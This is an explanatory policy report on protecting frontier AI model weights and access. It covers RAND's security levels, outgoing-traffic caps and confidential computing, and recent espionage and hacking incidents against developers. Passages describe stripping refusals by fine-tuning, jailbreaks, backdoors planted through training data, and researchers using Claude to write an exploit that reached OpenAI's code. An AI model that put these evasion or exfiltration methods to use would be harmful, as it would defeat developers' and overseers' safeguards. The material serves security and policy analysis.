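# Restricting or spreading frontier AI models: threat intelligence, security standards and direct government control

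## What is being restricted, and what can a government do about it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Developers, the companies that train these models, make money by letting as many customers as possible use them. But they also have reasons to keep the models away from thieves, hostile governments, and customers who would use them to break into computers or build weapons. These aims conflict, and in 2026 governments, especially that of the United States, began to intervene in how developers balance them.

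In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls, and let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it remotely. OpenBSD's maintainers need to know about the flaw to fix it, but someone who wants to crash a firewall needs the same information, and both might type an identical request into the model. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations that defend software and did not put it on general sale.

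### Training, weights and inference

Developers train a model by feeding it enormous quantities of text, images and other data. Each time the model makes a mistake, an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In a later stage, called post-training, developers refine the model for particular uses and train it to refuse harmful requests.

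Inference is the use of a model, after training, to answer requests, and it costs very little compared with training. The research organisation RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, estimated the computing cost at under half a US cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The strongest models have since become more expensive to use. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $125 per million output tokens, or 12.5 cents per thousand. This is the price users pay rather than the computing cost, but it is still tiny compared with the cost of training.

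This difference in cost is why the weights matter so much. When training ends, everything the developer paid for (the data, the computing power, the engineers' improvements to the method) has gone into one large set of numbers, stored like any other file. RAND put the size of a frontier model at terabytes, which ordinary disks can easily hold. Whoever has the file can skip training, but they still need chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the layout of the network that the numbers fit into. RAND's researchers thought a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. A small gang with few chips could serve only a few users with a stolen model, but a state with its own data centres could serve many.

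Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model, because a thief who returns one copy can keep others. The developer may not even notice the theft, since copying a file leaves the original in place. The thief's copy also lacks most of the safeguards that make a commercial model safe to sell. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests and answers, keep logs, and close the accounts of people who misuse it, and none of these controls are part of the file. The file does contain the model's trained refusals, but whoever holds it can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on a small, chosen set of examples.

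The same holds for weights that a developer publishes on purpose, which account for most of the experience with uncontrolled copies. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on openly released models, notes that developers cannot recall the models and that users can get round the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues add, however, that websites that host models can take a copy down, which is a real obstacle for casual misusers but not for someone who has already saved the file. A developer can also repair a flaw for every customer at once if the model runs on its own servers, but it cannot make the holders of copies install the repair. Some releases have been accidental. By 2024 RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing models from Meta and the French developer Mistral.

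### Four ways a capability spreads

Diffusion is the spread of a capability to more users, firms and countries. A capability can spread beyond its original developer by four routes.

Developers ordinarily sell access to a model through a hosted service. The weights stay on computers run by the developer or its cloud provider, and customers send requests through a chat application or an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send the requests. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API without giving them the weights. Customers receive the model's answers, and the developer can stop supplying them to any account at any time.

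Open-weight release means that the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of access levels, from models no outsider can use, through hosted access and published weights, to releases that also include the training data and code, with or without limits on use. People have good reasons to want more open releases. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient data to another company, and a research group that could never afford to train a leading model can study one or adapt it to a minority language.

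Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, so that the "student" acquires some of the "teacher's" abilities. It can require little data and money. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly spent about $10,000, excluding the initial training, on fine-tuning one of its models with the outputs of another. Distillation needs a teacher, so it cannot by itself take a model past the frontier. But it works even on models whose weights are secret, because a customer, or someone posing as one, can collect the outputs.

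The remaining route is theft, in which an intruder or an employee copies the file without permission. The thief gets what an open-weight release would have provided, but the developer never decided that the model was safe enough to publish.

| Route | What the recipient gets | Can the developer cut it off later? | Restrictions that touch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Answers | Yes, account by account | Limits on who may use the service, or for what |
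| Open-weight release | The weights | No | A decision, or a law, against publishing |
| Distillation | A second model with some of the abilities | Only the supply of further outputs | Limits on who may use the service; detection of bulk copying |
| Theft | The weights | No | Protection of the file |

Another developer can also reach the same capability through its own research, without any contact with the original model, and no restriction on that model would prevent this.

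Export controls on AI models restrict different things depending on what counts as the export. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that put the weights of certain closed models under export control, alongside advanced chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the rule, points out that it exempted models whose weights were public. The rule therefore restricted the transfer of unpublished weights across borders but not open-weight release. Seventeen months later the US Commerce Department issued a directive that Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes as treating a foreigner's use of a hosted model as an export, even though the weights never moved.

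There is a similar mismatch in proposed responses to distillation. Some US officials suggested restricting Chinese open-weight models in retaliation for alleged distillation from American ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Such restrictions might punish the distillation, but they would burden people who use the Chinese models and do nothing about the accounts used to collect the American models' outputs.

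Developers can also withhold a model's weights. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world, released its latest flagship without the weights, after years in which Chinese developers had led in open release. Tencent, also Chinese, instead reduced its Hy4 model's cyber functions before release. Reducing a model's abilities restricts all four routes at once, since nobody can buy, download, distil or steal an ability the model does not have. It works only until someone trains the ability back in, and it also deprives defenders who wanted to use that ability.

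### Guarding the file and choosing the users

People often use "securing a model" to mean either securing its weights or restricting access to it. Securing the weights means keeping the file that contains them from being copied, through encryption, locked-down servers, background checks on staff and limits on how many people and programs can read it. Restricting access means offering the model, or its riskiest functions, only to selected users, who send requests but never see the file. A trusted partner is an organisation that a developer gives access to the model before, or instead of, the general public.

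A developer can succeed at securing a model's weights but fail at controlling who uses the model, or vice versa. It could guard the weights perfectly and still sell answers to a criminal who signed up under a false name. It could also admit only a dozen carefully vetted partners and still have the weights stolen by a bribed engineer. RAND's researchers limited their study to the theft of weights and set aside the misuse of a legitimate API as a different problem that also needs attention.

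Developers who restrict access usually keep filters running as well, because a selected user can be dishonest or have their account hijacked. Attackers can try to get past those filters with a jailbreak, which is a request worded to evade a model's safeguards. They send it through the model's normal interface, so they don't need to steal anything.

Restricted access also covers several kinds of user with different purposes. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes between governments that want to assess a model, independent evaluators who test whether it is safe, and defenders who want to use it to find flaws in their own systems. An evaluator may need a version with the safeguards switched off, which a developer would be very unlikely to offer the public. A description of who has access is therefore incomplete unless it also states which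 version they can use and for what purpose.

The two kinds of protection affect each other in one respect. A model with paying customers has to run on computers that answer requests from the internet, so it can't be kept on a disconnected machine in a vault, as an unused model could. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University names large-scale use by untrusted users as one reason the weights are so hard to protect.

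### Four roles for a government

Governments can intervene at several points, and their possible roles differ mainly in how many of the developer's decisions the government takes over.

The least intrusive option is for a government to share threat intelligence with developers, who remain free not to act on it. Threat intelligence is information on who is attacking, their aims and methods, and how to recognise them. Spy agencies collect much that no company could lawfully or practically gather, and Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers have no access to the classified part. One existing channel is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced in 2021. It has run practice exercises for AI-related attacks, and CSET suggests that it could do more to share intelligence on threats to frontier AI. Developers can also tell the agencies about attacks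 on their own systems that the agencies do not see.

A government can go further and set security standards, which are written sets of protective measures that someone can check a developer against. RAND's five security levels could serve as such a standard. They run from SL1, which is enough to stop amateurs, to SL5, which is meant to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND is not a government, however, and its levels are not binding. The clearest government example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, which works with companies and outside experts on agreed practices for managing AI risks. Such practices can stay voluntary or become law. In either case, a security standard governs how a developer protects its model and lets the developer choose its customers.

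Approval means that a government, rather than the developer, decides who may use a model or whether it may be released at all. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers because it could not check each user's nationality in real time (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic, 2026).

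The most intrusive role is to own or run the developer, which can range from holding a minority stake to running a state laboratory where officials decide what to train. The US government does not fully own or run any of the leading American developers. The nearest precedent is the 10 per cent stake it took in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and RUSI notes that President Trump and other officials have favoured similar stakes in AI companies. A shareholder with a tenth of a company does not ordinarily decide which products it releases, so ownership gives control only when the stake is large enough or its terms are strong enough. The two most intrusive roles, approval and ownership, are commonly called direct control.

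A government can combine these approaches. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, provides for officials to inform developers by sharing their assessments of models. It also sets up a voluntary review for "covered frontier models", those that score above a threshold on a classified benchmark of cyber capability, in which officials may help choose the trusted partners. This comes close to approval, although the same section of the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence.

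## Why are model weights harder to protect when a model has many customers?

A developer that gains customers has to run its model on more machines, and each group of chips that answers requests holds a full copy of the weights. The copies end up in more buildings, exposed to more people and more network connections. The service also sends out more data, which makes it easier for a thief to hide a stolen file among legitimate traffic.

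### Where the weights sit

The weights are first created on the training cluster, the thousands of linked chips the developer uses to train the model. During training, the cluster saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished weights, and the developer stores these with the finished version. Researchers also want copies to test or fine-tune. At SL2, the second of its five security levels, RAND accepts that researchers may have made untracked copies, provided those copies get the same protection as the rest.

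A developer would have all these copies even with no customers. Inference adds many more. The chips use the weights for every token they produce, and fetching them from a disk each time would be far too slow, so the weights stay in the chips' memory. A large model does not fit on one chip, so the developer splits each copy across a group of them. Suppose one group can produce 10,000 tokens a second (an invented figure). A service that produces a million tokens a second then needs 100 groups, each holding a copy of the weights, and with ten times as many customers it needs 1,000.

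Encryption protects stored weights, but a server has to decrypt them before it can run the model. Conventional defences leave a gap while the weights are in use, as *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper ranks the most urgent work in AI security, based on interviews with more than 20 people in industry, government and research.

Serving customers in more places puts copies of the weights in more places. Some customers need very fast answers and others have to keep their data in a particular country, so the developer opens or rents data centres near them. Each new site has its own guards and technicians, and the weights have to be sent to it over a new link. A contract with a cloud provider also brings in that company's administrators and suppliers. According to Gekker and colleagues, know-how about running large models also passes between the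 companies in these partnerships. Some customers want to run the model on their own premises, which puts a copy in a building the developer does not control.

A thief needs only one copy of the weights. If each site had a 1 per cent chance of having its copy stolen in a given year, and the sites failed independently, a developer with ten sites would face a yearly risk of about 10 per cent, and one with a hundred sites about 63 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and real sites do not fail independently, because they may all run the same flawed software. Servers in the same room also share most of their risks, so the number of separately managed sites probably matters more than the number of servers.

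Weights are also harder to protect when more people have access to them. At SL3, RAND would let 20 people make copies of the weights and 50 work on them directly in an isolated network. Some of the experts RAND interviewed wanted to cut access to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. Limiting the number of people achieves little if a cloud provider's staff can reach the same machines. SL3 therefore denies outside services any access to the weights and requires machines that no other organisation shares, although cloud providers commonly put several customers on one machine.

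### RAND's five security levels

RAND published its levels in 2024, after interviewing more than 30 experts. For each level, it listed the minimum measures a developer would need to stop a certain kind of attacker. Every level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers whose attacks have no particular target | Access controls, logs and basic encryption; ordinary cloud data centres are good enough |
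| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort, and capable groups for whom the developer is a low priority | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; a secure system for encryption keys; tests by outside specialists |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists and disgruntled employees | A few central stores; no direct reading of the weights, even by authorised staff, outside an isolated network; two independent layers of defence |
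| SL4 | The standard operations of leading intelligence agencies and state-backed groups, which can mount over 100 a year | Weights in sealed setups; a limit, built into the hardware, on all outgoing data; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network or inside tamper-proof modules; eight independent layers |

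RAND describes systems at SL1 to SL4 as likely to stop most of the attacks each level is meant to withstand, but says only that someone could plausibly claim this of a system at SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft set of requirements by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), describes attacks at that level as operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

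It is hard to tell which level the developers have reached. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company then met SL3. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on protecting data centres and weights, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. This is one person's guess, and the speaker said that nobody had stated it publicly. If the guess was right, developers were selling frontier models that an intelligence agency could probably steal.

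The top levels call for isolation because RAND assumes that the most capable states would find new ways through other defences at a high pace. Any machine that answers requests from the internet runs software that handles input from strangers, and such software usually contains flaws. An ordinary attacker relies mostly on flaws that other people have already found, so prompt repairs stop many attacks. The most capable states keep stocks of flaws that the software's makers don't know about and so can't repair. More layers of defence help, but a machine with no outside connection gives these states much less to attack.

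A public service needs an internet connection, so its model can't be protected by keeping it offline. RAND concluded in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. That was a judgement rather than a measurement, and the experts disagreed most about the top security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Models that find software flaws, such as Mythos Preview, could give either attackers or defenders an advantage.

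### How customers loosen a cap on outgoing traffic

A developer can limit the total amount of data that leaves the machines holding the weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the output of language models, points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network, even by a method the defender did not foresee. But the limit cannot be lower than the traffic needed to send customers their answers.

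The following example is illustrative. A model has one trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at one byte each, so the file is 1 terabyte. The service produces one million tokens a second at about 4 bytes a token, or 4 megabytes a second of outgoing text. The developer caps outgoing traffic at exactly that rate. The shortest time in which anyone could copy the weights is the size of the file divided by the cap:

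1,000,000 megabytes ÷ 4 megabytes a second = 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days.

If the number of customers grows tenfold, the cap has to rise to 40 megabytes a second, and the time falls to 25,000 seconds, or about 7 hours, even though the file is no bigger and the developer has made no mistake.

These times assume that the thief uses the whole allowance, which customers would notice at once because their answers would stop. A thief who took only a tenth of the traffic would need 29 days with the original customers and 2.9 days with ten times as many, and the developer would have that much time to spot the theft.

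These times could be shorter, because a thief may not need the whole file. According to RAND, models still work reasonably well when each weight is rounded to 4 bits, or half a byte, so a thief might copy only half the file. A quarter of some models might also be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the file. Copying a tenth would cut a theft that takes 2.9 days to 7 hours, and one that takes 7 hours to 42 minutes.

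RAND's suggested cap for SL4 is much stricter, allowing data equal to about 5 per cent of the weights' size to leave a protected setup each year, although RAND says the right figure needs more research. For the example model this is 50 gigabytes, enough for roughly 400 tokens a second, while the service needs a million. The developer could divide the service among many protected setups, each with its own copy of the weights and its own allowance, but twenty setups could together release a full copy within a year.

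Larger models are easier to protect in this way, because the transfer time grows in proportion to the file's size. RAND warns that the approach may stop working if much smaller models acquire dangerous capabilities.

### Defences that try to keep both aims

#### Limits on outgoing traffic

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that at least one company, Anthropic, already uses traffic limits. It also recommends requiring every message that leaves an inference server to match an incoming request. A program planted on the server could then send data out only by disguising it as answers to someone's requests. Checking customers' identities makes it harder for a thief to send those requests anonymously.

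A developer can compress answers before sending them, then lower the cap on outgoing data without slowing the service. This makes the weights slower to copy because ordinary text compresses much more than weights do. If compression shrank the text in the example tenfold, the copying time would rise from 2.9 days to 29, but a tenfold increase in customers would cancel the gain. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also proposes keeping the most capable model behind a weaker one. The strong model answers short questions through a very narrow channel, and the weak model writes the full text for the customer.

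The experts RAND consulted disagreed heatedly about output caps. Some thought they were extremely useful and almost no burden on legitimate users, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to the service. Part of the disagreement may come from how much legitimate output a cap has to allow. A cap can be tiny compared with the weights if it only has to allow a researcher's test results, but not if it has to allow the output of a popular service.

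#### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while they are decrypted on a server. The chip has a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, which the rest of the machine cannot read. Before the weights arrive, the chip produces a cryptographic proof of which program is running inside, a step called attestation. The sealed area gets the key and decrypts the weights only if the program is the approved one. RAND adds that the program must be able to output only the model's answers, never the weights or the key.

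If this worked fully, a developer could use rented data centres without trusting their administrators. It could even place a model on a customer's own machines and keep the weights secret, so additional sites would add much less risk. This defence addresses the conflict between protecting the weights and having many customers more than the others do.

In 2024 RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was important, but RAND judged it not yet ready for production. By 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI were working on it for inference, as were Amazon and Anthropic, but Gekker and colleagues still found a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems. Different makers' chips lacked a common format for attestation, and most of the work covered inference rather than training. Several members of Gekker's team work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers,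 but that interest is more relevant to the team's recommendations about testing than to its finding about the gap.

The hardware also has gaps. Thiergart and colleagues report that some of the protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the server's main processor rather than on the AI chip itself. Chip makers also don't promise protection against physical attacks, which is a serious omission for a developer that rents machines, because other people have physical access to them.

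The size of the slowdown remains unclear, and Gekker and colleagues list proper performance measurements among the work still to do. An area that administrators cannot read is also difficult to monitor and repair, and a security team investigating a suspected break-in cannot simply look inside.

#### Hardware modules that hold the weights

A stronger version would put the weights in a purpose-built device. Organisations that issue the internet's security certificates already keep their most valuable keys in hardware security modules, which use a key on request but never reveal it. RAND proposed a similar module for AI models. It would perform inference and limited fine-tuning inside a tamper-proof case, with no function for sending out the weights. RAND expected public services to need many such modules to reach SL5.

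In 2024 RAND knew of no working example of a module that stops model weights from being copied out. In 2026 Gekker and colleagues ranked designing and building one as the eighth most important task in the field, so developers could not yet rely on such modules. They are difficult to design because a large model needs many chips that exchange data quickly, and weights could leak through any connection between them. A developer that wants to add capacity quickly also needs a way to copy weights from one module to another, which the modules should prevent.

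#### Two-person authorisation

Requiring two people to approve a sensitive action protects against a dishonest employee and against an outsider who has taken over one employee's account. At SL3, RAND requires at least two approvals for changes to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, must agree before anyone copies the full weights. At SL4, a change to the code that controls access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours so that others have time to object. At SL5, nobody may work with the system alone.

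Requiring a second person to approve changes is the most mature of the defences, since it relies on ordinary software and management rules rather than new hardware. It can fail if anyone has an emergency way to bypass it, and RAND insists that there must be none. It also delays repairs. An engineer who finds a fault at night has to wake a colleague, and customers may have to wait while the colleague reviews the repair. At SL5, the developer has to leave the service down if the only quick repair would break a security rule, which would be hard for a company with millions of paying customers.

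#### Separate networks for research and serving

Research does not need a public connection, so a developer can isolate its research even if it cannot isolate the public service. RAND's plan for SL5 keeps training, and any research that needs direct access to the weights, on a network with no outside links. Several people must approve anything that leaves, and the total may not exceed 50 gigabytes a month. Copies of the weights for the public service may leave only inside the hardware modules, which do not exist yet.

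Developers can introduce weaker forms of separation sooner. At SL3, a researcher may run any program on the weights if the machine limits how much data comes out, for example to 1 gigabyte a month per researcher. At that rate, one researcher would need more than 80 years to copy out the example model. RAND also suggests a limit of about 50 accounts, since 50 researchers working together could copy it out in 20 months.

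Full isolation was still a plan in 2026. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and have focused on buildings and chips because these take years to prepare. Isolation would mainly inconvenience researchers. Much of the popular software for finding faults in models or studying how they work needs unrestricted access to the weights, so its users would have to go to an isolated room. Training one model across several distant data centres might become impossible, because each store of weights would have to stay within a single facility and large transfers between stores would have to travel on encrypted disks.

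### Why training needs protection too

Guarding customer-facing servers does not protect the knowledge of how to build the model. Developers keep finding methods that get more out of the same chips. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that extends the security levels to research ideas. At that pace, two years of improvements let a developer reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power. A rival that stole those methods could train its own model without needing the weights.

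Ideas are much smaller than weights, so limits on outgoing traffic do little to stop them leaking. An employee can describe a training method in a conversation, and a visitor can read it off a screen. Research code is on many engineers' machines and in shared documents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways for ideas to leak, and the people they consulted rated human weaknesses as a serious risk with every type of attacker. The study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, giving each person only the part of the work they need. The early steps resemble ordinary good practice. At the highest levels, the developer would restrict researchers' travel and communication, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this to disrupt daily work more than protecting weights does.

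A developer that thinks thieves are more likely to want its weights than its ideas might reasonably protect the weights to SL4 and the ideas only to the equivalent of SL2. The two can't be fully separated, because someone who steals the weights can work out some of the methods behind them.

An attacker could also tamper with the model instead of copying it. Someone who can alter the training data or code may be able to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular signal. The developer would then deliver the altered model to every customer, so the potential damage grows with the number of customers.

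Isolating the training network does not remove this risk, because the training data still comes largely from outside. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding this data in a separate area until automated checks and human reviewers have cleared it, but they concede that the best available checks are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Software is easier to check. RAND recommends that developers keep a trusted copy of their security software and frequently compare it with the running version, but a new model's weights have no earlier, trusted version to compare against.

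## Who is trying to steal from AI developers, and have they succeeded?

People have taken technical files, login credentials and, according to US prosecutors, recordings of private meetings from AI developers. Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights, although such a theft could easily stay secret.

### Who is after the secrets

In December 2026, the New York Times published an investigation into spying on American technology companies, based on court documents and interviews with more than 20 people, including former law enforcement officials and company employees. According to Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google*, an Italian summary of the investigation, the spying comes from China, Russia, the Gulf states and rival companies.

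In one case, a woman approached an engineer from Google's AI division at a gym in New York. She said she came from a town near his and shared his love of climbing. He turned down her invitation to dinner, ran into her near his hotel the next day, and reported her. Google's security team later told him she was very probably a spy. A member of that team said suspected cases of this kind had almost doubled in a year, many of them involving AI staff. The cases are unproven, and some of the increase may come from employees learning to report such meetings.

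OpenAI trains its staff to expect approaches from spies. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes one training scenario in which a stranger with a child at a playground asks an OpenAI employee about work and turns out to be a spy. Company leaders have also warned about bribes, seduction and eavesdropping in cafes, and employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

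According to Ekonomist's *Çin'in gizli çip operasyonu deşifre oldu*, the New York Times reported that China's Ministry of State Security had run a secret operation for at least two years to help Chinese companies obtain advanced chips and to gather intelligence on the AI industry. This is some evidence that the ministry takes a strong interest in AI, but not that it tried to steal model weights.

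ynet's *התחזו לעובדי אנת'רופיק* reports that hackers pretended to be a known Anthropic employee and asked an expert at a research institute for comments on using Claude, Anthropic's model, in military systems. The security company Proofpoint links the hackers to China. The group usually won someone's trust and then sent a link that stole their login details. It most recently targeted fewer than ten experts on AI policy, so it was probably more interested in what the US government would do next than in how to build a model.

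### Trade secrets

The best-established case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026, a US jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Key4biz, apparently describing the same case, reports that a Google employee with ties to China took more than 2,000 confidential files about the company's data centres. Files like these are not a model, but they could help a rival build the computers that train one.

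Developers also accuse their competitors of theft. OpenAI and Apple have been in court over claims that employees took confidential files to their new jobs, and Elon Musk's company xAI has made a similar claim. Theft is hard to distinguish from ordinary experience in such cases, because engineers who change jobs inevitably remember some of their earlier work.

### Conversations

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found a recording device, wrapped in toilet paper, behind a television in a conference room that executives used, and they set up a camera. According to the criminal complaint, as described in Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, the camera filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, looking behind the television on 5 October. Guards found a similar device that day in a bag with his wallet and identity papers. The complaint alleges that he had asked an AI tool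 at work where employees met outside partners, and that someone had used his partner's chatbot account to ask how to build and remotely operate a recorder.

The FBI arrested Alfozan on 8 or 9 October (accounts differ), and OpenAI dismissed him. Prosecutors later said that his computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations made throughout September. Many of these contained possible trade secrets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). But RMF24's *Podsłuch w sercu OpenAI. Urządzenie ukryto za telewizorem* reports that the device staff found behind the television had been there for only two days. If both accounts are right, most of the recordings came from another device or an earlier hiding place, and OpenAI did not notice the eavesdropping for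 weeks.

It is unclear whom the recordings were for, if anyone. Prosecutors say that Alfozan was in frequent contact with people linked to the Saudi government. They also say that a member of the Saudi military paid for a flight for his wife and son, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). But they have charged him only with intercepting conversations, not with stealing trade secrets or economic espionage, and Key4biz reports that they have no evidence he acted for a foreign government. One judge doubted whether he should stay in custody without evidence for a more serious charge, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). Another judge released him in November on a $1 million bond. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing secrets for Saudi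 Arabia. His trial should begin in January 2027, and he faces up to five years in prison.

### Accounts and code

The best evidence on how well developers keep hackers out comes from security researchers, who look for flaws and report them, often for a reward. In July 2026 three researchers from a small company called Hacktron got into OpenAI's private code, starting from its public discussion forum. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI* gives the steps:

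1. The researchers found a flaw in the way Discourse, the outside service that hosts the forum, handled images.
2. They asked Claude Opus 4.8, in a version for vetted security workers, to write code that exploited the flaw, but this didn't work. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day the new model had succeeded.
3. The code got them into the forum's server, where they could collect login tokens, which prove to a website that a user has already signed in.
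4. The tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees. Through an employee's account, the researchers could read files in OpenAI's private code and suggest changes to them.

The operation took less than 72 hours and cost under $3,000 in AI use, and OpenAI paid the researchers a $6,500 reward, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). People familiar with OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal, whose report Mint carried, that this store of code contains the methods that make its models faster and more efficient, but probably not the weights. OpenAI said it had fixed the problems and had found only "limited reads" of private data. But the researchers say they stopped when they realised they could reach sensitive material, so the reads may have been limited more by their restraint than by OpenAI's defences.

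In early October another security company, Cathedral, told Anthropic that it had got into the developer's internal systems. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Cathedral's AI agents got in through flaws in business software from outside suppliers and took less than 12 hours to find routes to meeting transcripts, salaries and Slack messages. Some of the messages were about Anthropic's most advanced models.

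Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but said it had not reached customers' conversations, code or weights. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, which gives the fullest version of the reply, Anthropic said it had detected the activity through its own monitoring before Cathedral reported it, and had closed the access the same day. It also said Cathedral had exaggerated the danger to national security and broken the rules of the testing programme by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

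Both companies have reasons to tell the story their way. Cathedral sells security services to the US government, so an alarming report is good advertising. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Washington Post and concluded that Cathedral had found something serious and that Anthropic could have done much better. Vox reached a similar conclusion in a November article that also covered the Hacktron break-in and the recording device. According to Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, a former OpenAI researcher told Vox that such conversations could show how a company trains its models, even if nobody got the weights.

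People have also used models without permission. In April 2026 Anthropic investigated a report that outsiders had gained access to Mythos Preview, which it was offering only to selected organisations. Hours later OpenAI accidentally made several unreleased models available in Codex, its programming app, according to Holmes and Drew's *New Security Breaches at Anthropic and OpenAI Proved Mark Zuckerberg Right*.

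### Weights

The International AI Safety Report found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025. OpenAI says it has no sign that Alfozan improperly accessed weights.

The closest case since then involves Fireworks AI, a company that runs open models for other businesses. In October 2026 attackers got into its development systems through a cloud provider that hosted some of its machines. Fireworks listed model weights among the compromised data, according to Inc. Russia. The original weights of open models are public, so the loss matters mainly if the attackers took versions that customers had adapted and kept private. Fireworks does not train frontier models, but frontier developers also rent machines from cloud providers and could be attacked the same way.

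The lack of known cases is reassuring only if thefts usually come to light. Suppose, for illustration, that someone initially puts the chance that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights at 30 per cent. If nine in ten such thefts became public, hearing of none should lower that estimate to about 4 per cent. If only one in ten did, it should lower the estimate to about 28 per cent.

The public would probably hear of few such thefts by states. The developer may not notice the copying, or might notice and keep quiet, and a spy agency would have no reason to mention it. A hacker stole data from OpenAI in 2023, but the public learned of it only in 2024, and OpenAI had reportedly not told the authorities, according to Improve the News' *OpenAI Data Stolen in 2023 Hack*.

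Some people go further and suggest that China already has the weights. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, calls it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing them, but offers no evidence. After the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview, a security expert told Fortune (2026) that if members of a random online forum could get in, China already had. The expert was talking about access to the model, not its weights. A senior US official made a similar argument about Cathedral, saying that Chinese organisations would have little trouble doing what a new company had done.

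These arguments show that a theft may be feasible, not that it has happened. Anthropic says that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used Claude to improve its own models. This is weak evidence against a theft, because DeepSeek would have had less reason to do so if it had Claude's weights. But the Chinese government could have stolen the weights and kept them from Chinese companies.

### How secure are the developers?

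NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people familiar with OpenAI who said that staff had raised concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They said staff had warned that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information with relative ease. Anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details behind many of its projects. OpenAI says that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show its security programme is working.

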